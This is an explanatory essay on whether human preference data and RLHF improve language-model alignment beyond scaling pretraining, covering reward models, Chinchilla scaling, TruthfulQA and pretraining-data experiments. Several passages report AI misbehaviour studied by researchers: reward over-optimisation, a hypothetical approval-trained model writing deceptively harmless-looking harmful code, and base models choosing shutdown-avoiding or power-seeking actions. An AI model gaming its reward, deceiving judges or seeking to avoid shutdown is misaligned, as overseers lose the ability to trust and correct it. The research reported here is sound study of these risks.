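# Whether human preference data improves alignment beyond what scaling pretraining provides

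## The question and the terms it needs

Companies train large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and code. It is then trained further on material from people, including records of which of two answers someone thought better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters and this further training to those of a larger model, with 175 billion parameters, that had not received it.

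The result leaves open the question of what human preferences add to a model's alignment that a larger model or more text would not. Alignment here means how far a model uses the ability it has to do what its users and developers intend. The small model learned from answers that people wrote as well as from their choices between answers, so the result cannot be attributed to the choices alone. People may also prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether the model that produced it has the right aims.

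### One prompt through the whole process

*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the further-trained models it named InstructGPT, shows two replies to the same request, or prompt: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences."

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a list of 65,536 tokens. The model calculates the probability that each token on the list comes next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The adjustable numbers in the calculation are called parameters. GPT-3, the larger model in the 2022 comparison, has 175 billion of them.

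In pretraining, developers run a model over a large amount of text (400 billion tokens for Askell and colleagues, mostly web pages and books) and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Scaling means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computing used in pretraining. Developers often increase all three together, but each has its own cost and can have its own effects.

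GPT-3 responded to the moon prompt with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, each to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because on a web page a line like that could easily be followed by others in a list of exercises. A larger base model can also continue a prompt this way. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has more than twice GPT-3's parameters. The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

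A demonstration is an answer a person writes for the model to imitate. Here it might be three sentences about astronauts in words a small child knows. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on many such examples. The training task is still next-token prediction, but the text is now always an answer that someone considered good.

For a comparison, the person picks the better of two answers instead of writing one. InstructGPT answered the moon prompt with a single sentence saying that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see. *Constitutional AI* (2022) prints another feedback-trained model's reply to the same prompt, which mentions NASA, Apollo 11, the year 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin. A six-year-old could follow InstructGPT's sentence but would learn very little from it, while the other reply has the facts but perhaps too many of them.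 A judge's choice between the two replies is one item of preference data. When the judge is another model, researchers call this AI feedback.

People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, and it is trained to return higher numbers for answers people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, called the policy, answers the moon prompt and thousands of others. The reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. According to Lambert, RLHF differs from imitation because its training signal applies to the whole answer instead of each token and also marks answers to avoid.

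The stand-in is imperfect. If the judges slightly preferred answers with a cheerful last line, a policy trained against the score for long enough might end every answer that way, whatever the subject. The score would keep rising as the answers got worse, which is called over-optimisation. Developers limit it with a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's answers become less likely under the model it started from. Any performance the policy loses on other tasks during this training is called an alignment tax. To show whether the training helped, researchers usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the new model's answer to a stated rival's.

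In 2022 this was more or less the whole recipe. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which Lambert says also includes supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers that can be verified, such as solutions to mathematics problems. A finished model of 2026 therefore differs from its base model in many ways, and we can learn little about preference data in particular by comparing the two.

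### What a model can do and what it does

Capability is what a model can do under some prompt or after enough attempts, and it can go unused. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for. It produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. On repeated tries it answered about half the time, so it had some of the ability.

Ouyang and colleagues traced such behaviour to the training objective, which they called misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". Their argument applies even to large, well-trained models, since a perfect predictor of web pages would still give an unhelpful continuation wherever a web page would probably have one.

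They defined the right goal using three criteria from Askell and colleagues, who call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for details it lacks and redirects misguided requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant is accurate and calibrated, so claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is also honest about its own abilities, which takes more than imitating a humble expert. A harmless assistant avoids giving offence, refuses to help build a bomb and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

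Askell and colleagues admit that the criteria are partly subjective and conflict with each other. Helping a bomb-maker harms someone else, and no assistant can fully satisfy both people. Honesty is also hard to measure, because it requires a model's output to match what the model "believes". Ouyang and colleagues had no way to determine what a model believes, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether its statements are true.

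A poor score on any of these criteria doesn't show whether the model could have done better. Askell and colleagues note that even a perfectly aligned agent can fail, because it holds a false belief or because the task is beyond it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to tell the cases apart. They studied Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Informally, they call a system misaligned if it can do a task that we want done but "chooses" not to. A system that lacks the ability is just incompetent. Their more exact definition covers a model that outputs B where the user would prefer A. The model is misaligned if it is capable of both outputting A and distinguishing situations where users want A from those where they want B. They count a model as capable of a behaviour if a better prompt, or fine-tuning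 on far less data than pretraining used, produces it.

Chen and colleagues tested this on programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code despite the bugs helped only a little. Codex could evidently produce the better code, since it did so after the correct examples. The evidence for the other half of the definition is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed that Codex could easily learn to detect the instruction. They also considered whether Codex did worse merely because the bugs were unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely, since public code is full of similar bugs.

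The same wrong answer can be a failure of capability or of alignment. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked models what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. This reply would be a failure of capability if the model had never learned to separate the superstition from the facts, so that no prompt could get a better answer. Better pretraining would be the obvious remedy. It would be a failure of alignment if the model described broken glass when asked for a physicist's answer, but otherwise repeated the superstition because sentences about broken mirrors so often end that way. Training the model to imitate the web more closely would then make the problem worse.

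It is hard to say which of these GPT-3 was. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of prompt made a large difference to how often it avoided falsehoods, but not to how often its answers were both true and informative, so much of the improvement may have come from evasive answers. Asking the same question repeatedly gives another clue. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias, a consistent tendency towards one wrong answer, and variance, or inconsistency between attempts, and treats bias as the sign of a model pursuing the wrong objective. But a model that had learned the superstition as fact would repeat it just as consistently, so researchers still have to vary the prompt.

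Much more capable models show the same separation. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) started from 89 tasks for agents that use a computer's command line. They removed a necessary detail from each request, placed it where the agent would find it, and put an irrelevant instruction next to it. Their alignment score multiplies the rate at which an agent solves the task after seeing the detail by the rate at which it ignores the irrelevant instruction.

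| Model | Original tasks solved | Used the detail | Ignored the irrelevant instruction | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |

This is a narrow sense of alignment, and the irrelevant instructions were mild, such as creating a marker file. The experiment also does not show which part of training caused the difference between the two models. Still, two agents of nearly equal ability differed threefold in how well they kept to the user's request.

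### More pretraining or more judgements

A developer can put additional effort into pretraining or into collecting human judgements and training with them. Ouyang and colleagues report that training their largest RLHF model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. The RLHF figure doesn't include the pay of about 40 contractors.

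The case for scaling pretraining instead of collecting preference data would be stronger if base models behaved better as they grew, or if a good prompt could improve a large base model's behavior as much as feedback does. There is some evidence for both. Askell and colleagues prompted their base models with 4,600 words of invented, well-mannered conversation. Scores on tests of the three criteria rose, and the largest models benefited most. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and training compute. However, it studied chat models, so its correlations do not isolate the effect of pretraining. Its own explanation is that benchmarks so closely correlated with capability may just measure capability rather than safety.

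The case for human preference data would be stronger if it fixed faults that scaling leaves unchanged or makes worse. Its gains would also have to hold up against a baseline with the same base model, the same demonstrations, a careful prompt and answers of similar length. Untruthfulness may be one such fault, since Lin and colleagues found that the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. They had discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biases the test against that model, but the pattern also appeared in families not used for the filtering. The models dated from 2021 or earlier, and the finding is stronger evidence against scaling than for preference data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that changing the content of the pretraining text also shifts alignment, at least in models far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

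### A weak claim and a strong one

"Preference data improves alignment" can mean two things. The weak claim is that preference data makes models more useful to people. The strong claim is that it gives models the right aims, so that they keep doing what people intend in situations no judge has evaluated.

A win rate tests the weak claim directly, and Ouyang and colleagues were careful not to claim much more. They wrote that they had aligned their models to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

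The strong claim needs more evidence because a comparison records only the judge's approval. When explaining the moon landing, a policy that aims to inform the child and one that aims to please the judge could write the same three sentences. Their answers would differ when the judge cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good. For example, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a highly capable model trained on user approval, if sufficiently misaligned, might write obfuscated code that looks fine even on careful inspection but does something harmful. Judges would give that code a high win rate, so evidence for the strong claim has to come from work whose quality someone can check without relying on the judges' approval.

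## What pretraining supplies: more text and different text

The value of preference data depends on what a base model would have done without it. A developer can try to improve a base model's behaviour by adding parameters, adding text, or changing what the text contains. The 2020 summarisation study and the 2022 instruction-following study compared their feedback-trained models with base models that had more parameters but were trained on about the same amount of text, so neither study shows how feedback compares with more text or different text.

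### Why a base model copies its corpus

For every token in the corpus, pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and the loss is the average penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that web pages continue "If you smash a mirror, you will" with bad luck 70% of the time and with broken glass 30% of the time. A model that assigns those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 10% to bad luck and 90% to broken glass has an average loss of 1.64, and training pushes it back towards 70% and 30%. The 70/30 split has the lowest possible loss, so a perfect predictor would reproduce the patterns in its corpus, including superstitions, at the same rates.

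Models also learn good habits from the corpus, which contains correct physics, patient tutorials and polite replies. Which kind of text a model continues depends largely on the prompt. The method of choosing tokens can then exaggerate a habit. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token when they tested models on TruthfulQA, so a continuation with 51% of the probability would appear every time.

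Lin and colleagues also separated two sources of false answers. Some come from predicting the training text poorly, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Correct arithmetic fits the corpus better than wrong arithmetic, so a model that predicted the corpus better should make fewer such mistakes. Others are "imitative falsehoods", false answers with a high likelihood on the training text, such as the superstition about mirrors. They expected scaling to make arithmetic errors rarer but imitative falsehoods more common.

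### More parameters or more text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3 models of three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and concluded that RLHF did more for users than a hundredfold increase in model size. Their conclusion is about parameter count, since models of every size were pretrained on the same amount of text.

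The earlier study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), has the same limitation. According to its appendix, it used models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The number of parameters varied tenfold, but the amount of text varied by at most 50%.

Developers had a reason to put their money into parameters. An analysis from 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the computing make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the division between parameters and text that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of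 computing. One of their three methods fitted the results to a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a model with more parameters must train on less text. The best split between parameters and text minimizes the sum of the last two terms.

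All three methods gave nearly the same result, that parameters and text should increase in about equal proportion. With ten times the computing, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule regardless of the run's length, which understated how well short runs could do.

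*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. The largest GPT-3 had fewer than 2, less than a tenth of the recommended amount. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 had about 230, because it was trained on the same text with far fewer parameters. The 2022 comparison therefore set a small model with plenty of text against a large one that had too little by this rule. The large model still used more than 100 times as much computing, but OpenAI could have trained a better predictor for the same money. A better predictor would not necessarily have been a better assistant.

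Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computing as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on a large set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. These were the only two comparable runs at that scale, but according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other researchers have since replicated the finding that training text should grow roughly in proportion to parameters. One group found that the best ratio depends on data quality, with better data requiring fewer tokens per parameter.

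Developers have since trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, partly because smaller models are cheaper to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. But comparisons within a model family still tend to vary only the number of parameters. A table in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives 2 trillion tokens for each of the three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

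### How base models behaved as they grew

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote them so that some people would answer falsely. Smaller models were generally more truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, an openly available variant of GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

Some of this may be an effect of the scoring, which counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. For the question about the smashed mirror, the smallest GPT-3 in the comparison produced "You smash a mirror," which is true but useless. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and only the largest model produced the superstition. Larger models also gave more informative answers in general, so they had more chances to be wrong. The best result came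 from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. Its answers were true 58% of the time, but both true and informative only 21% of the time. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

Two further tests suggest that the scoring does not fully explain why larger models did worse. In a multiple-choice version, which leaves less room for evasion, larger models again did worse than smaller ones, although none did significantly better than guessing. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary trivia question of the same form. Larger models did better on these questions but worse on the originals, where they could repeat a popular misconception.

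The trend did not hold for every model family. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on Gopher, tested models trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. TruthfulQA scores rose between 1.4 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the largest model was the first to clearly beat random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Chinchilla, which had fewer parameters than Gopher but was trained on more text, scored higher still.

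| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Pretraining text | 300 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| TruthfulQA, no examples in the prompt | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| TruthfulQA, ten examples in the prompt | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Mean toxicity score of unprompted text | 0.081 | 0.087 |
| Pronouns matched to the right person | 71.4% | 78.3% |

The scores with ten examples deserve less weight, because Lin and colleagues designed the test for models that see no examples and suspected that examples would make models look more truthful than they are. The 14-point gain without examples is harder to dismiss. Hoffmann and colleagues took it as evidence that better modelling of the pretraining text can substantially improve truthfulness, and noted the "stark contrast" with the earlier result.

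It's not clear why the families differ. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training mix and 16% of GPT-3's, and they may repeat fewer superstitions than web pages do. Or a model may need to be capable enough to recognise a quiz, where correct answers are the likely continuation. Neither DeepMind study varied the mix by itself, so both explanations are guesses. But the original finding was about adding parameters to particular families trained on particular text, so it does not support a general claim that better pretraining makes models less truthful.

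*Scaling Language Models* tested models for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. Each model continued about 10,000 sentence openings from web text, 25 times each, and an automatic classifier scored the results. After a toxic opening, larger models wrote more toxic continuations, up to about 7 billion parameters, where the trend levelled off. Without an opening, toxicity was low at every size and slightly below that of the training data. Chinchilla's extra training text also made almost no difference.

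This is to be expected from better prediction. On the web, insults tend to follow insults, and a larger model matches the tone of its prompt more closely. It can also match a polite tone. When a prompt cast Gopher as a respectful conversation partner, the increase with model size disappeared.

Larger models were also better at recognising toxic text. With 20 examples, the largest Gopher reached 0.76 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, while the small models did no better than guessing. Larger models were therefore both better at recognising offensive text and more likely to continue it. By the definition Chen and colleagues used for Codex, this looks more like a failure of alignment than of capability, at least where the user wants an inoffensive continuation. Gender bias showed no consistent relation to size. Predictions improved at about the same rate for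 African American and White-aligned English, so the gap between them didn't close.

#### Newer base models

All of these models date from 2022 or earlier. Two more recent studies trained base models from scratch and tested them before any fine-tuning. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that an ordinary base model with 1.7 billion parameters gave harmful completions to 44% of prompts designed to elicit them. *Alignment Pretraining* put a base model with 6.9 billion parameters in the role of an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The model chose that action 45% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the result suggests almost no preference rather than a harmful one. Neither test is strong evidence about much larger base models, but at these sizes pretraining on an ordinary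 corpus still does not reliably produce good conduct.

The web also now contains many conversations with chatbots, in which the assistant answers questions and sometimes refuses harmful requests. A base model that has read enough of them might explain the moon landing when asked, whereas GPT-3 responded with more requests, because an answer has become a more likely continuation. Preference data would then have less to add. It would also have influenced the base model indirectly, since many of those chatbots had been trained with RLHF.

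Neither study measures how far this has gone. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest, because it trained one model on a corpus with most text mentioning AI removed. This would have removed some chatbot conversations along with news, fiction and research papers. The model behaved better as a result, so text about AI did more harm than good on that test, though the result doesn't isolate the effect of the conversations. The study's base models were also trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions near the end of pretraining, to familiarize them with the format. Such models have learned to do more than predict web pages, so comparisons with GPT-3 understate how much help they have already had.

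### Labelling bad text instead of imitating it

A developer can also change the corpus without making it larger. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, worked with very small models, of 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio. They wanted the models to avoid three things: offensive text, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the standard style guide. Their most successful method, conditional training, works as follows:

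1. Software splits each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code.
2. An automatic scorer rates each piece, for example by the probability that it is offensive.
3. Pieces that score well get a marker meaning "good" in front of them, and the rest get one meaning "bad".
4. The model learns to predict the next token as usual, with the markers as part of the text.
5. When someone uses the model, the software puts the "good" marker first, and the model continues with the sort of text that followed that marker in training.

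The model still learns facts and grammar from the bad text, but it also learns that this text belongs after a different marker. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. The models did nearly as well as ordinary ones on language tasks but were worse at writing working code.

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the timing of the markers matters. They trained models normally at first and used conditional training for only the second half or the last tenth of the text. For personal information, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. Conditional training from the start also made models more resistant to automated attacks. Ten rounds of attacks extracted as much personal information from these models as one round did from models with late markers. No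 method stopped the attacks, and the scores were still rising after the tenth round.

Despite its title, this study is only loosely about human preferences, because the scores came from a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a style checker, not from people comparing answers. Korbak and colleagues used the same tools to evaluate the finished models, so they would have missed any problem the tools could not detect. Their comparison with later training also leaves out RLHF as developers practise it. They tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but dropped it because the results were not competitive with their other methods. They did show that feedback can be used during pretraining and that the same signal worked better there than it did later, so developers do not quite have to choose between more pretraining and more feedback.

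### Removing text and adding text

Removing bad text is the simplest change, and developers do it routinely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing pornography, unnecessary personal data and duplicate passages from the corpus, followed by separate safety training with demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Because the same model went through both steps, its behavior doesn't show how much each contributed.

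Maini and colleagues found that removing harmful text from pretraining data, on its own, made a model comply with more harmful requests. They used a classifier to rate web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then trained one model on ordinary text and another only on text rated 0. Both models then went through instruction and safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics. The ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained on text rated 0 complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

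Rewriting the harmful text gave better results. A language model rewrote passages rated 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the danger or the history. One example turns a caption about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation between a parent and child. Adding these versions lowered compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues based on the worst passages, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, lowered it to 25.1%, and adding essays on the ethics of the same requests lowered it to 20.0%. The full recipe also inserted a warning marker throughout harmful passages, much as Korbak and colleagues had done, and lowered compliance to 8.4%.

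Of the evidence here, the refusal dialogues come closest to a direct test of assistant conversations in pretraining text. They helped, but Maini and colleagues wrote them for this purpose. Conversations that people post online are more varied, and some show assistants complying with bad requests.

*Alignment Pretraining* studied the effect of pretraining text about how AI systems behave. If a corpus is full of stories in which AIs deceive their makers, a model told that it is an AI assistant might act deceptively too. The experiment used four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the ordinary corpus. For another, a filter replaced most text about AI, which made up roughly 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of artificial documents. In one model's artificial documents, AIs in difficult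 situations behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

The documents were based on the situations in 2,671 test questions, which came from articles and similar sources. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
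|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had a large effect on both sets of questions. Documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect. They moved the model to roughly the level of guessing on one set and had no effect on the textbook questions. The model evidently learned more than the answers to particular questions, although both sets came from the same language model and had the same two-choice format. Preferring the better of two described actions also doesn't show that a model would behave well in a real task with tools and a goal. The study notes this limit and adds that its models were too weak for such tests.

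Removing text helped here but hurt in the experiment by Maini and colleagues. Their filter removed harmful material that a model needs to recognise in order to refuse it, while this one removed descriptions of how AIs behave, which a model can apparently do without. In both studies, good examples worked better than removal alone.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also argues against relying on removal, because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful. It proposes inserting short reflections on safety at regular intervals in the pretraining text. Whether or not that remedy works, the argument is plausible, since a chemistry encyclopaedia may be safe to read and still teach a model most of what it needs for a dangerous answer.

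### Whether the effects last

Models go through a lot of further training after pretraining, and a change to the corpus is of limited use if that training erases its effect. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on text classification to see whether they had lost ability, so the test does not show whether the models stayed inoffensive.

Before any fine-tuning, Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model gave harmful completions to 11% of prompts, against 44% for a model with ordinary pretraining. After safety training with example refusals, both were near zero, so testing them only at that point would have made the corpus changes look pointless. The difference returned after fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics problems, when the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 8.4%.

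The timing of the warning markers also mattered. When they appeared only in the safety training, compliance after the mathematics training was about 30%. Safety training seems to have suppressed the ordinary model's behaviour without removing it. Maini and colleagues present this as a weakness of alignment after pretraining in general, but their safety training consisted of imitation, and they did not test whether training on preference data would have lasted better.

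*Alignment Pretraining* found that training on preference data did not remove the difference made by changing 1% of the pretraining text. All four models learned to imitate 2.15 million example conversations and then trained on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO). When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the ordinary corpus still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added documents about aligned AI.

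The documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, which the test measured, while the safety examples in the later training mostly dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests. The result therefore doesn't show that text improves alignment more than preferences do. Preference pairs about deception might have closed the gap, but the experiment included none. The mismatch may also explain why the best model got slightly worse on the test during post-training.

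Unexpectedly, after the later training, the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. That would fit Maini and colleagues' findings about the cleanest text and Korbak and colleagues' decision to label bad text and keep it. But each configuration in *Alignment Pretraining* was trained only once, so this result could be chance.

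The added documents did not prevent models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, from sometimes behaving badly in general. They also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the score on one test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining. Adding them only in the last 1% of training gave most of the benefit, with 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout, and lowered the common-sense score less. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

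We can't learn from these experiments what text alone would do without preference data, because chat models did most of the writing. *Alignment Pretraining* generated its documents with models including GPT-5 Mini and an instruction-trained version of OLMo. Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 for much of the rewriting and GPT-4 to label examples for their classifier, and Zhou and colleagues list RLHF among GPT-4's training methods. So some of the judgement about what a good assistant does came from people comparing answers, and it reached the new models as ordinary text. Separating the effect of text from that of preference data would require a corpus of examples written by people, or by models never trained on preference data.

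## How comparisons become a training signal

In pretraining, the correct answer for each example is the token that actually came next. A comparison records only that someone preferred one whole answer to another, so developers need a way to turn that preference into a change in the model's parameters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* developed a procedure for summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it two years later to a wide range of instructions. Both teams started from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), fitted a reward model to people's comparisons, and used its scores to train the policy. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the reward-model and policy training.

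### From choices to scores

The answers people compare can come from sources other than the model being trained. For summaries, OpenAI used outputs from the current policy, the SFT model and several baselines, along with summaries written by Reddit users. Most of the 2022 comparisons were between answers from SFT models.

Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each judge by asking for a ranking of four to nine answers instead of a single choice. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, with each answer appearing in eight of them. A reward model trained on these overlapping pairs in shuffled order overfitted after one pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting.

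Human rankings provide very little data compared with pretraining. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information. Even if judges had ranked nine answers for every one of the roughly 33,000 prompts, the rankings would fit in 76 kilobytes, whereas GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. That amount of data can't teach a model much about the world, but it may be enough to select among behaviours the model already has.

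The reward model begins as a copy of an SFT model. Developers remove its last layer, which gives a probability for every token, and put in one that returns a single number. They then rely on a simple assumption about judges, known as the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead for A gives nearly 100%. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice:

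loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to InstructGPT's one-sentence reply about the moon landing and 0.2 to the more detailed reply. The difference of 1 implies a 73% chance that a judge prefers the shorter reply. If the judge prefers it, the loss is 0.31. If the judge prefers the detailed reply, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores in the opposite direction almost three times as hard.

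The reward model's training data contains no target scores for individual answers. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores to make the demonstrations average 0. The differences between scores reflect how consistently judges choose one answer over another, not how much better it is. If 99% of judges prefer a letter without a spelling mistake, the best-fitting difference is 4.6 points. If half the judges miss a dangerous error in medical advice and choose at random, 75% prefer the correct version, and the difference is only 1.1 points.

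A single score also can't represent every pattern of opinion. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores fits these majorities, so the reward model can do no better than rate all three answers the same.

### The reward and its penalty

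Once the reward model is ready, the policy's reward for an answer is the score minus a KL penalty:

R = r − β log(π/π_SFT)

In this formula, π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_SFT is the probability that the SFT model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training raises an answer's probability from 10% to 45%, the logarithm is about 1.5, so at β = 0.5 the deduction is about 0.75. An answer that has become less likely gets a small bonus.

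With the penalty alone, the best the policy could do would be to copy the SFT model, faults included. The score gives it a reason to change. With the score alone, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the policy could collapse into a single kind of answer, or drift towards answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. Scores for such answers mean little, and Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token to limit the resulting over-optimisation. (They also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, to protect the model's other abilities.)

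Collapse would happen even with a flawless reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest average score gives the top-scoring answer every time. It would answer every request for a bedtime story with the same story, even if another scored almost as high.

### Proximal policy optimisation

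The reward model scores a finished answer, but the policy generates that answer one token at a time. Both OpenAI studies used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to adjust the policy's token choices based on the score. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced PPO for simulated robots and video games.

The policy writes a batch of answers, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, predicts the reward from the text so far. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer does better than predicted and less likely if it does worse. The prediction matters because prompts differ in difficulty. A score of 0.8 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.3, but poor on one where it usually gets 1.5.

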